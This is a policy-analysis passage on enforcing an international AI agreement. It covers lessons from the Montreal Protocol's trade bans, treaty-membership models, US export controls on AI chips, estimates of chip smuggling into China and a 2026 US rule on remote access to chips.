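The parties asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel whether they could ban the third group of goods. The panel's July 1993 answer appears in UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993). The panel considered identifying these goods by looking for residues or inspecting the factory.

A few products retained traces of the CFCs used to make them. Inspectors could screen these products with a portable gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates a sample into its components, and then confirm the result in a laboratory. But some tests would destroy the product, and governments had not agreed on a testing method or on how much residue would prove that a factory had used CFCs.

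Most products made with these chemicals would have carried little or no residue. A solvent evaporates after it has cleaned a part, and CFCs used to release a plastic casing from its mould don't stay on the casing. The panel thought it theoretically possible to identify the solvent from the pattern of dirt left on a part, but knew of no study of the method. Factory inspections would have needed the cooperation of the exporting companies and their governments, and a non-member would have had little reason to cooperate. Customs officers would not have known which products to check first, because "virtually every product in trade" might include a component made with one of the chemicals.

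The panel also thought a ban would come too late to matter, because it could not take effect until after members had phased out both halons and CFCs, and nearly every country with major factories of this kind had already joined. In November 1993 the parties agreed, in UNEP's *Decision V/17*, that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage, and asked the panel to review the matter periodically. The panel, known as TEAP, took up the same question for methyl bromide, a pesticide (TEAP 1997). The parties never adopted a ban on goods of this kind.

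The proposed import ban on goods made with uncertified AI would face the same detection problem. Inspectors might do somewhat better if a product's designer had used a hosted service, which leaves invoices and account records. The parties to the ozone treaty could also give up without much harm, because CFCs were being phased out and few of the remaining outsiders made such goods. AI models will not go out of use in the same way, and the outsiders could include some of the world's largest manufacturers.

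Governments can instead require manufacturers to declare what they used. The United States did this for its own market with a labelling rule for products manufactured with the controlled chemicals (Federal Register, 1993). Regulators had to decide how a component's label should carry over to the product that contained it. A similar label for AI would probably work for honest firms and for those whose records a member state could inspect, but a supplier in a non-member state could leave the label off at little risk.

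### How membership grew

Membership grew quickly. The figures in the table are based on the joining dates in UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009), and they include the European Community as a member alongside its states.

| Year | Joined during the year | Members at year's end | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 30 | 30 | |
| 1989 | 22 | 52 | Treaty takes effect in January |
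| 1990 | 13 | 65 | Ban on importing the chemicals begins in January; members agree to pay poorer countries' costs |
| 1991 | 8 | 73 | Fund for poorer countries begins work |
| 1992 | 23 | 96 | |
| 1993 | 34 | 130 | Ban on exporting the chemicals begins in January |

Membership was complete when Timor-Leste became the 196th party on 16 September 2009, according to UNEP's *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009).

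The dates fit the idea that countries joined to avoid the bans. Twenty-two joined in the year before the import ban began and 23 in the year before the export ban, while fewer joined in between. But even more joined in 1993, after both bans had started. Some of those were new states, such as Slovakia and the Czech Republic, that inherited membership from a state that had broken up.

The expert panel wrote in 1993 that the existing bans were already influencing non-members, but gave no example of a country that had joined because of them. South Korea may be one. It exported refrigerators, cars and electronics, so a ban on products containing CFCs would have hurt it more than most countries, and it joined in February 1992. This is a guess based on the date and the exports, because governments join treaties for many reasons and the ratification record doesn't include them.

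### Why a trade ban can tip countries into joining

A trade ban works only if outsiders would lose more from it than they gain by staying out, and if they believe that members will impose it. These requirements usually conflict, because harsher penalties tend to be less believable. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the ozone treaty avoided this conflict. Its threat was credible because members wanted to ban trade with outsiders anyway, to keep CFC production from moving abroad.

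Barrett adds that members never had to impose the bans, because the threat was enough. That is hard to reconcile with the import ban being binding from January 1990, when most of the world's countries were still outside the treaty. Perhaps Barrett means that the bans stopped little trade, which would fit the panel's remark that few non-members had major factories.

The threat also becomes stronger as more countries join. Suppose staying out gains a country 30, because it can sell what members have given up, but costs it 1 for every member that bans its trade. If joining is worth 0 and there are *n* members, then:

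value of staying out = 30 − *n*

With ten members, staying out is worth 20, and the country stays out. With 31 it is worth −1, so the country joins, which raises the cost for those still outside. If every country has the same figures, all the rest follow. A treaty that starts with ten members falls apart, because each of them would gain by leaving, while one that starts with 40 ends up with everyone. (The 30 in the example is invented and has nothing to do with the 30 parties of 1988.)

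The result depends heavily on how much the outsider gains by staying out. If that gain is 500, no trade ban in a world of about 200 countries can outweigh it, because the loss from a ban can't exceed about 200. A government that sees superintelligence mainly as a prize may value staying out that highly.

The gain from staying out may also grow with membership. Suppose it starts at 30 and rises by 0.5 for each new member, because the outsider faces less competition. Joining is then worthwhile only when there are more than 60 members. If the gain rises by 1 for each new member, joining is never worthwhile. With CFCs, the import ban limited this growth because an outsider could not sell to the customers its former competitors had stopped supplying. But a government that wants to be first to superintelligence gains whenever a rival stops, even if it cannot sell to that rival's citizens.

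Markets also differ in size. Suppose 100 other countries could join and a ban by all of them would cost the outsider 100, as before. Three large markets now account for 25 each, and the other 97 countries together account for the remaining 25. If any two of the large markets join, the ban costs at least 50 and the outsider joins too. If only one does, 20 small countries must also join to raise the cost above 30. If all three stay out, a ban by all 97 small countries would cost the outsider only 25, which is too little to make joining worthwhile.

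The large markets joined the ozone treaty early. The United States ratified in April 1988, the second country after Mexico, and Japan, the Soviet Union and the European Community had joined by the end of that year. An exporting country deciding in 1989 whether to join therefore already stood to lose most of its rich customers if it stayed out. A coalition of middle powers on AI would start with far less market access to deny.

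Members would be more willing to impose some bans than others. A ban on importing AI services protects members' own firms from competition, so governments would probably be glad to keep it. A ban on chip exports reduces the sales of companies such as Nvidia, which would lobby for exceptions. Barrett adds that penalties must apply to members that break the rules as well as to countries that stay out, since otherwise a country could avoid the penalties by joining and then ignoring its obligations.

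### Other explanations for the treaty's success

Trade bans were one of several unusual features of the treaty. An OECD study also lists the treaty's payments to poorer countries, reliance on scientific advice, procedure for tightening controls and compliance procedures as important innovations. Any of these might explain part of the treaty's success, as might circumstances that had little to do with its design.

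Giving up CFCs turned out to be fairly cheap. According to the expert panel, the main substitute in refrigeration, HFC-134a, cost between $3.30 and $6.00 a kilogram in 1993, three to five times the 1986 price of CFCs. A refrigerator that needed 200 grams would have cost at most about a dollar more to fill. Car makers changed over quickly, and the panel expected almost all new models in the United States to use the substitute by the end of 1993. Barrett also points to a large benefit from giving up CFCs, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer. In terms of the example above, the gain from staying out was small, so even a weak ban could have outweighed it.

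A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, which also helped. They were best placed to develop the replacements, and the treaty opened a new market for them while it closed the old one. DuPont, for example, planned to close its CFC plants in developed countries by January 1995 and concentrate on substitutes. The AI industry is similarly concentrated, with a few companies making the advanced chips and a few more training the leading models, but nobody has a substitute for frontier AI that those companies could sell instead.

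Payments to poorer countries probably played a large part in China's and India's decisions to join the treaty. In 1990, members agreed to cover developing countries' costs of complying through a Multilateral Fund. Barrett reports that rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to it by July 2007. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992, and each accepted the amendment on payments the day it joined, which suggests that they joined partly for the money. The payments don't explain as well why countries such as Malaysia and Thailand joined in 1989, before the agreement, unless they expected the offer.

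Money was still attracting countries to the treaty after the trade bans had begun. UNEP's *Report Of The Ninth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1993) records the chair of the fund's committee telling delegates that about 50 developing countries had yet to join and that many would do so within a year or two. The committee wanted $510 million for the next three years. At the same meeting, a member that shared a customs union with several developing countries said it could not keep out products that used CFCs. Another delegate replied that other members had found ways to do so.

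American leadership is the hardest of these explanations to separate from the trade bans. If the United States had stayed out, the bans would have harmed outsiders much less, and American producers could have supplied those countries. Early American ratification may have persuaded other governments by example, by the threat of losing access to the American market, or both.

These explanations apply to different countries. The bans probably mattered most to exporters of appliances and electronics, and the payments to large, poor countries whose use of CFCs was growing. Cheap substitutes made joining easier for everyone. The treaty is good evidence that a trade ban can help when the gain from staying out is modest, but much weaker evidence about cases where governments believe the gain is enormous.

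### Evidence from other treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada and others, is the broadest study of which treaties achieve their aims. Hoffman describes it in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

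Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. Some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for instance, was associated with more child labour.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that in treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design choice that seemed to improve results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not seem to help. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

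An AI agreement would presumably count as a security treaty even if its members enforced it through trade, so the finding about trade and finance treaties offers it little support. The finding about enforcement is more relevant. But fines and expulsion punish members, and the study does not separately assess bans like the one in Article 4 of the ozone treaty, which penalises countries that never joined.

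Comparing treaties this way can also mislead, because countries choose which treaties to ratify and often choose those they already meant to follow. Simmons, a political scientist, writes that the statistical corrections for this are "highly imperfect". Governments also choose enforcement provisions, and may accept them mainly in treaties they expect to keep. Compliance that seems to result from enforcement might then be due to their prior willingness to comply.

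To combine results measured in different units, the team converted each into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. It shows how clearly a study could distinguish an effect from zero, not how large the effect was, because a tiny effect in a very large dataset can produce a high z-statistic. An average for a whole field can also hide a treaty that worked, so the average for environmental treaties may not describe the ozone treaty.

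The study found larger effects when measuring from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations changed governments' behaviour. It is also possible that governments signed once they had already decided to change.

Treaties negotiated by a few countries, which Poirier puts at fewer than about five, did better than those from large forums. Poirier and Hoffman think large negotiations may weaken a treaty's terms because the drafters have to satisfy everyone. For an AI agreement, this would favour having a few governments with large markets write a strict text first and open it to others later. In the example with three large markets, two were enough to bring the outsider in.

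## US export controls on AI chips since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's supply of chips for advanced AI, the longest-running attempt to deny hardware to AI developers. China has much more to gain from advanced AI than countries had from staying outside the ozone treaty. The United States has aimed to stay ahead of China, whereas an agreement like the draft by Scher and colleagues would have to hold developers below a fixed limit. Controls that slowed China without keeping it below that limit could therefore meet the American aim but not the agreement's.

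### Why chips are a point of control

Only a few companies can carry out each step in making an AI chip. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that Nvidia designed about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025, and that its chips provide over 66% of the AI computing power in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed most of the rest.

All of these designers except Huawei rely on TSMC to make their leading chips. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took a record 72.5% of the revenue of the world's contract chip makers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and the Chinese company SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares include chips for phones and cars, and TSMC's share of AI chips is higher.

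The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK hynix at 50% of that market, Samsung at 33% and the American company Micron at 18% (rounding brings the total to 101%). Chip factories also depend on ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits.

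The US government and several allies restrict chipmaking equipment and memory as well as finished AI chips. If they restricted only the chips, China could still buy the equipment and make its own.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

US rules identify the chips that need a licence mainly by their performance. The October 2022 rule scored a chip's arithmetic as follows:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

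Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800 (1,979 times 8). The threshold was 4,800, but a chip needed a licence for China only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections between chips and left their computing speed almost unchanged. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 of the resulting A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year.

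In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped its test of chips' connection speed and added lower thresholds for arithmetic performance, including one at a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370. It had only 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at answering users' questions. Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s. If an AI agreement limited chips by a published score, manufacturers would probably design chips just below the limit.

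Other rules depend on the buyer. The Entity List names foreign firms that need a licence for American goods and technology, often including items that other firms in the same country can buy freely. Huawei has been on it since 2019. A listed firm can easily get round the restrictions if it can buy through one that is not listed. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026).

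An example order illustrates how the foreign direct product rule works. Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company orders 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, a Taiwanese company builds them into servers, and the servers are shipped to Malaysia. A month later, the Malaysian company sells the servers to a lab in Shanghai.

Nvidia designed the chips with American technology, and TSMC's factory uses American machines. Under the rule, that gives the United States jurisdiction over a chip above the threshold if it is bound for China. The resale to Shanghai therefore needs an American licence, although the seller is Malaysian and the chips were made in Taiwan. For most of the period since 2022, the first sale, to Malaysia, would have needed a licence only in certain cases, such as when the Malaysian firm had a Chinese parent company or the seller knew that the servers would go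 on to China.

American police cannot arrest the Malaysian seller in Malaysia, but the Commerce Department can add the firm to the Entity List, and prosecutors can charge anyone in the United States who helped. Nvidia and its server makers have too much to lose to ignore such a listing, so the seller would have trouble getting more chips from them.

### The rules from 2025 to 2026

Since a Malaysian buyer could usually get chips without a licence, the obvious way round the controls was through third countries. The Commerce Department tried to close it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule. The rule divided the world into three tiers:

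1. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions.
2. Most other countries could each buy about 50,000 H100s, or the equivalent, through 2027. Buyers and governments that accepted American security conditions could get more.
3. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none.

The limit for an entire second-tier country equalled the size of the hypothetical lab's rented cluster. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not to export open weights.

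This rule was the closest any government has come to treating whole countries differently in the chip trade, as jurisdictional certification would. But the tiers followed alliances and security ties more than the quality of a country's AI regulation, so a second-tier country could not move up by passing better safety laws. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Officials complained that it was too bureaucratic and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Since the caps never took effect, nobody knows whether they would have worked.

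Policy towards China then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20. It relented in July, but by then the Chinese government had begun discouraging its firms from buying the chip. On 8 December the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). Exporters must show that these sales will not reduce supply to American customers, but IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that the rule gives no method for judging this.

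Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that Nvidia was restarting H200 production for China by March 2026. Few of the chips have arrived. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

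The American position in late 2026 is therefore mixed. The US still bars sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, to Chinese buyers. The same month, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres abroad and began to require licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The administration remains divided over how far to restrict overseas sales (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026).

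### How many chips smugglers moved

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun once the A800 and H800 could no longer be legally sold to China. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that he knew of no public evidence of it before October 2023, but had heard from industry sources that large operations were under way by early 2024. Some smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers already sent to China onto other machines.

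The largest known smuggling case involves Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 US authorities arrested one of its co-founders and charged two other people. Prosecutors allege that the three diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, using false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits (summarised in BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026).

Estimates of the total number of AI chips smuggled into China convert different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by the H100's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

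Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China uses one method that starts from the cases reported by prosecutors and journalists, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of these come from two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI lowers the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators found between 10% and 80% of the trade, most likely about 25%, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

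The other method is based on the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). After allowing for buyers who avoid dealers, it estimates a total of about 700,000 chips.

The two results are close, but each depends on a number that nobody has measured well. For example, the true total is eight times as large if investigators found 10% of the trade as it is if they found 80%. The results are also not fully independent of earlier estimates, because Epoch AI took much of its dealer method from CNAS (2025). CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. It had found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites, and the sellers' claims about their stock implied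 about 100,000 H100s.

ChinaTalk gets a lower total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. It raised its estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after the indictment in the Super Micro case became public, so the next indictment may well change the estimate by a similar amount.

Customs records provide a partial check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report a much larger discrepancy for Taiwan, with China recording 75 times as many server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan recorded in exports to China.

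Part of that discrepancy is innocent, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped, and many of the servers contain no AI chips. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. Drawing partly on private data, they estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1,000 watts a chip, that could be as many as 1.5 million chips, or fewer if the figure includes cooling. Their estimate covers a later period than Epoch AI's, so the two may not conflict.

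Documents that name the chips show far less of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that searches public records, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million and found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips. These figures show that the trade exists but give little indication of its size.

### Smuggled chips compared with other supplies

ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power available to Chinese users puts smuggling in proportion.

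| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these figures, smugglers brought in about as much computing power as Nvidia and AMD sold legally, though the measure undervalues the H20 because it leaves out memory. Rented computing is the largest source and the least certain. Renting was generally legal for most of this period, so it was more a gap in the controls than a violation of them.

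The 660,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled would be several times the size of a large training cluster and would provide about as much computing power as the American lab xAI had at the end of 2025. But they did not go to one lab, and a dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. It is unclear how well buyers can keep large clusters running when Nvidia will not service them.

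The United States can keep its lead even if thousands of orders for 300 H100s get through, but one such order could be enough to breach an agreement with a low fixed limit. On the assumptions used for the invented lab, training on that many chips would exceed the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in a little over three months.

### What China can make for itself

Huawei is China's main maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million far more powerful chips. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's best chip of the year, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

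Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese HBM. Half of the total will use a slower kind. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

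Manufacturing is the other limit. SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips together, which helps with some tasks but makes the system harder to program and more likely to fail. The Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete the training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

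These limits will ease. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is still only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but Huawei's output in that one year would have at least 240 times the computing power of the invented lab's cluster.

### China's share of computing and the gap between models

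About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (He Yingchen, 2026) reports from the same research that China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but that many of those chips are weak. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. These figures are based on where chips are located, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

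The controls account for only part of the difference. American technology companies spend more on data centres than anyone else, and would have bought most of the world's AI chips without the controls. But the restrictions do have some effect, since Chinese buyers have paid 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for smuggled chips. At double the price, a fixed budget buys half as many chips. If the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a lab that paid double for all its chips would work at about 71% of its normal pace.

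The gap between American and Chinese models is much narrower than the gap in computing power. Chinese labs tend to publish their models' weights, while the leading American labs mostly keep theirs private, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

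The measured gap depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. None of these comparisons covers unreleased models.

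Gan's equation suggests how a country with so much less computing power can stay so close. The gap stops changing when the follower moves as fast as the leader. If the leader gains one month of progress each month, then:

1 = own research + 0.106 × gap

A follower whose own research runs at two thirds of the leader's pace settles about 3.1 months behind. If denying it chips halves that pace to one third, it settles 6.3 months behind. Even with no research of its own, it would be only 9.4 months behind, because it keeps learning from the leader. These numbers are only illustrative, because the rate at which knowledge spreads, 0.106 per month, comes from a scenario rather than measurement. But if knowledge spreads at anything like that rate, a chip ban can add months to the gap but not many years.

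### Did the controls slow Chinese labs or help their suppliers?

Supporters of the controls, including McGuire, argue that China cannot replace the chips it has lost access to. BISI cites an estimate that, without chip exports to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing capacity as China. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei and Nvidia give a ratio of about 26, which is within that range. Chinese labs' choices also support the argument. Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to its use of Huawei chips.

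Critics reply that the controls created a protected market for Nvidia's Chinese rivals. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). The shortage of Nvidia chips also gives Chinese labs a reason to write software for Huawei's chips and report problems with them, which is how Nvidia's software became so good. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China is "right behind us". He has an obvious interest in selling to China, but the critics' argument could still be right.

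H200 sales to China might have shown what Chinese firms would do if they could buy freely. If the controls made firms turn to Huawei, lifting them should have reduced Huawei's sales. But the Chinese government has held back the imports, so this has not been tested. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make this year. The Chinese government evidently wants its own chip industry badly if it is willing to leave that many chips in storage, and it may have wanted one regardless of US policy. It already had a reason to worry about American supplies before the 2022 controls, because Huawei had been on the Entity List for three years.

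Supporters and critics of the controls are probably right about different periods. Chinese labs have had fewer and worse chips than they would otherwise have bought, and DeepSeek lost time as a result. Chinese chip makers have also gained customers they might not have won in open competition. The supporters have the stronger argument if the aim is to keep a lead during the next few years, because Huawei is so far behind. The critics' point matters more for an agreement that has to last decades, because Huawei doesn't have to catch up with Nvidia to supply a dangerous training run.

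### If the target is a small country

If China belonged to the agreement and the offshore developer were in a small country with no chip industry, that country could not develop its own chips as China has done with Huawei and SMIC. It would have no large home market to pay for a chip industry, and all the companies that could sell it chipmaking machines would be in member states.

China would also stop being an alternative supplier if it enforced the rules. The hypothetical lab's 50,000 chips are less than 6% of Huawei's output this year, so even a small leak would be enough to equip the lab. Members would have to track Chinese chips as well as American ones. None of the six companies that Belfield would require to report, at a minimum, is Chinese, so the registry would have to add at least Huawei and SMIC.

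Small countries can lose their supply of AI chips quickly. In late 2026 Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. According to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Super Micro then told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks paused loans for related projects. Some of those customers had presumably done nothing wrong. To attract small countries, an agreement would need a way to restore supplies to honest buyers.

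A small country may still have some bargaining power. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the parts of the supply chain that a country's own firms occupy and those located on its territory. Vietnamese firms occupy one part, but four are located in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing by contractors. A host government could threaten to disrupt that work, though it would risk driving the foreign owners away.

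Smuggling could be easier or harder than it has been in China. A single successful scheme could supply the lab, since the Super Micro case alone involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times what the lab needs. But shipments are easier to hide in China, which has dozens of dealers and many large buyers. In a country with one frontier lab, investigators would know where to look, and the lab's chips alone would need about 50 megawatts of electricity.

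The chips already in the country would remain the hardest problem. The computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. After three years at that rate, new sales would provide 16 times as much computing power each quarter as they do now. The lab's old H100s would fall behind, but the draft's training limit is fixed, and they could still exceed it in 14 hours. Unless the chips could be disabled remotely, members would need the host government's help to shut them down.

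## The November 2026 US rule on rented computing

Until November 2026, a Chinese lab that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. The Malaysian data-centre company in the earlier example needed an American licence to sell its 1,000 B200 chips to a lab in Shanghai. It generally did not need a licence to keep the chips in Malaysia and let the lab use them over the internet, although the lab could train the same model either way.

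The difference came from what counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, advised in 2009 that the controls did not cover selling computing capacity over a network. It repeated this advice in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A customer who rents a chip receives the results of its calculations, but the chip does not move.

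Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever the company itself is located. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May. A Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary therefore could not buy a server containing these chips without a licence, even from another company in Singapore, but it could rent the same server. Renting became very common, and ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad provide more than a third of the AI computing power available to Chinese users.

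### Megaspeed

The company most closely associated with this gap is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre operator that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies.

What happened to the chips is less certain. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing them on. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports a suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to them. Johnson writes only that some of the chips may have gone to China, and mentions scrutiny by policymakers but no charges.

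Shipping the chips to China without a licence would have violated US export controls, but renting them out to Chinese customers would generally have been legal at the time. Epoch AI counts the chips in estimates of smuggling, but if Megaspeed kept them outside China and rented them out, they should be counted as rented computing instead.

The new rule came out within days of Huang's resignation, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. But officials had already been working on it for some time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

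### What the rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applied immediately, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule covers ordinary AI computing, but it uses the term "super intelligence" chips because a recent executive order adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

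Under the main requirement, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places. BIS decides on applications case by case.

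BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading a Chinese customer's chips over several linked buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider serving Chinese customers from separate facilities.

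The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If the Malaysian company bought its B200s to serve local banks and later rents them to the Shanghai lab, it needs a licence for the change of use, even though the chips do not move. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company was not a party to the original export, for example because it bought the chips second-hand.

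US export controls normally don't apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually up to 25%. This rule has no such minimum, so a covered American chip remains covered after a Taiwanese factory builds it into a server, even if the chip is a small share of the server's value.

Data centres already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop serving them or "face future export restrictions".

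The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, whoever the final customers are. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the required reports are filed, which Stan says must be done monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list. The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of closed models.

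### How many chips the threshold allows

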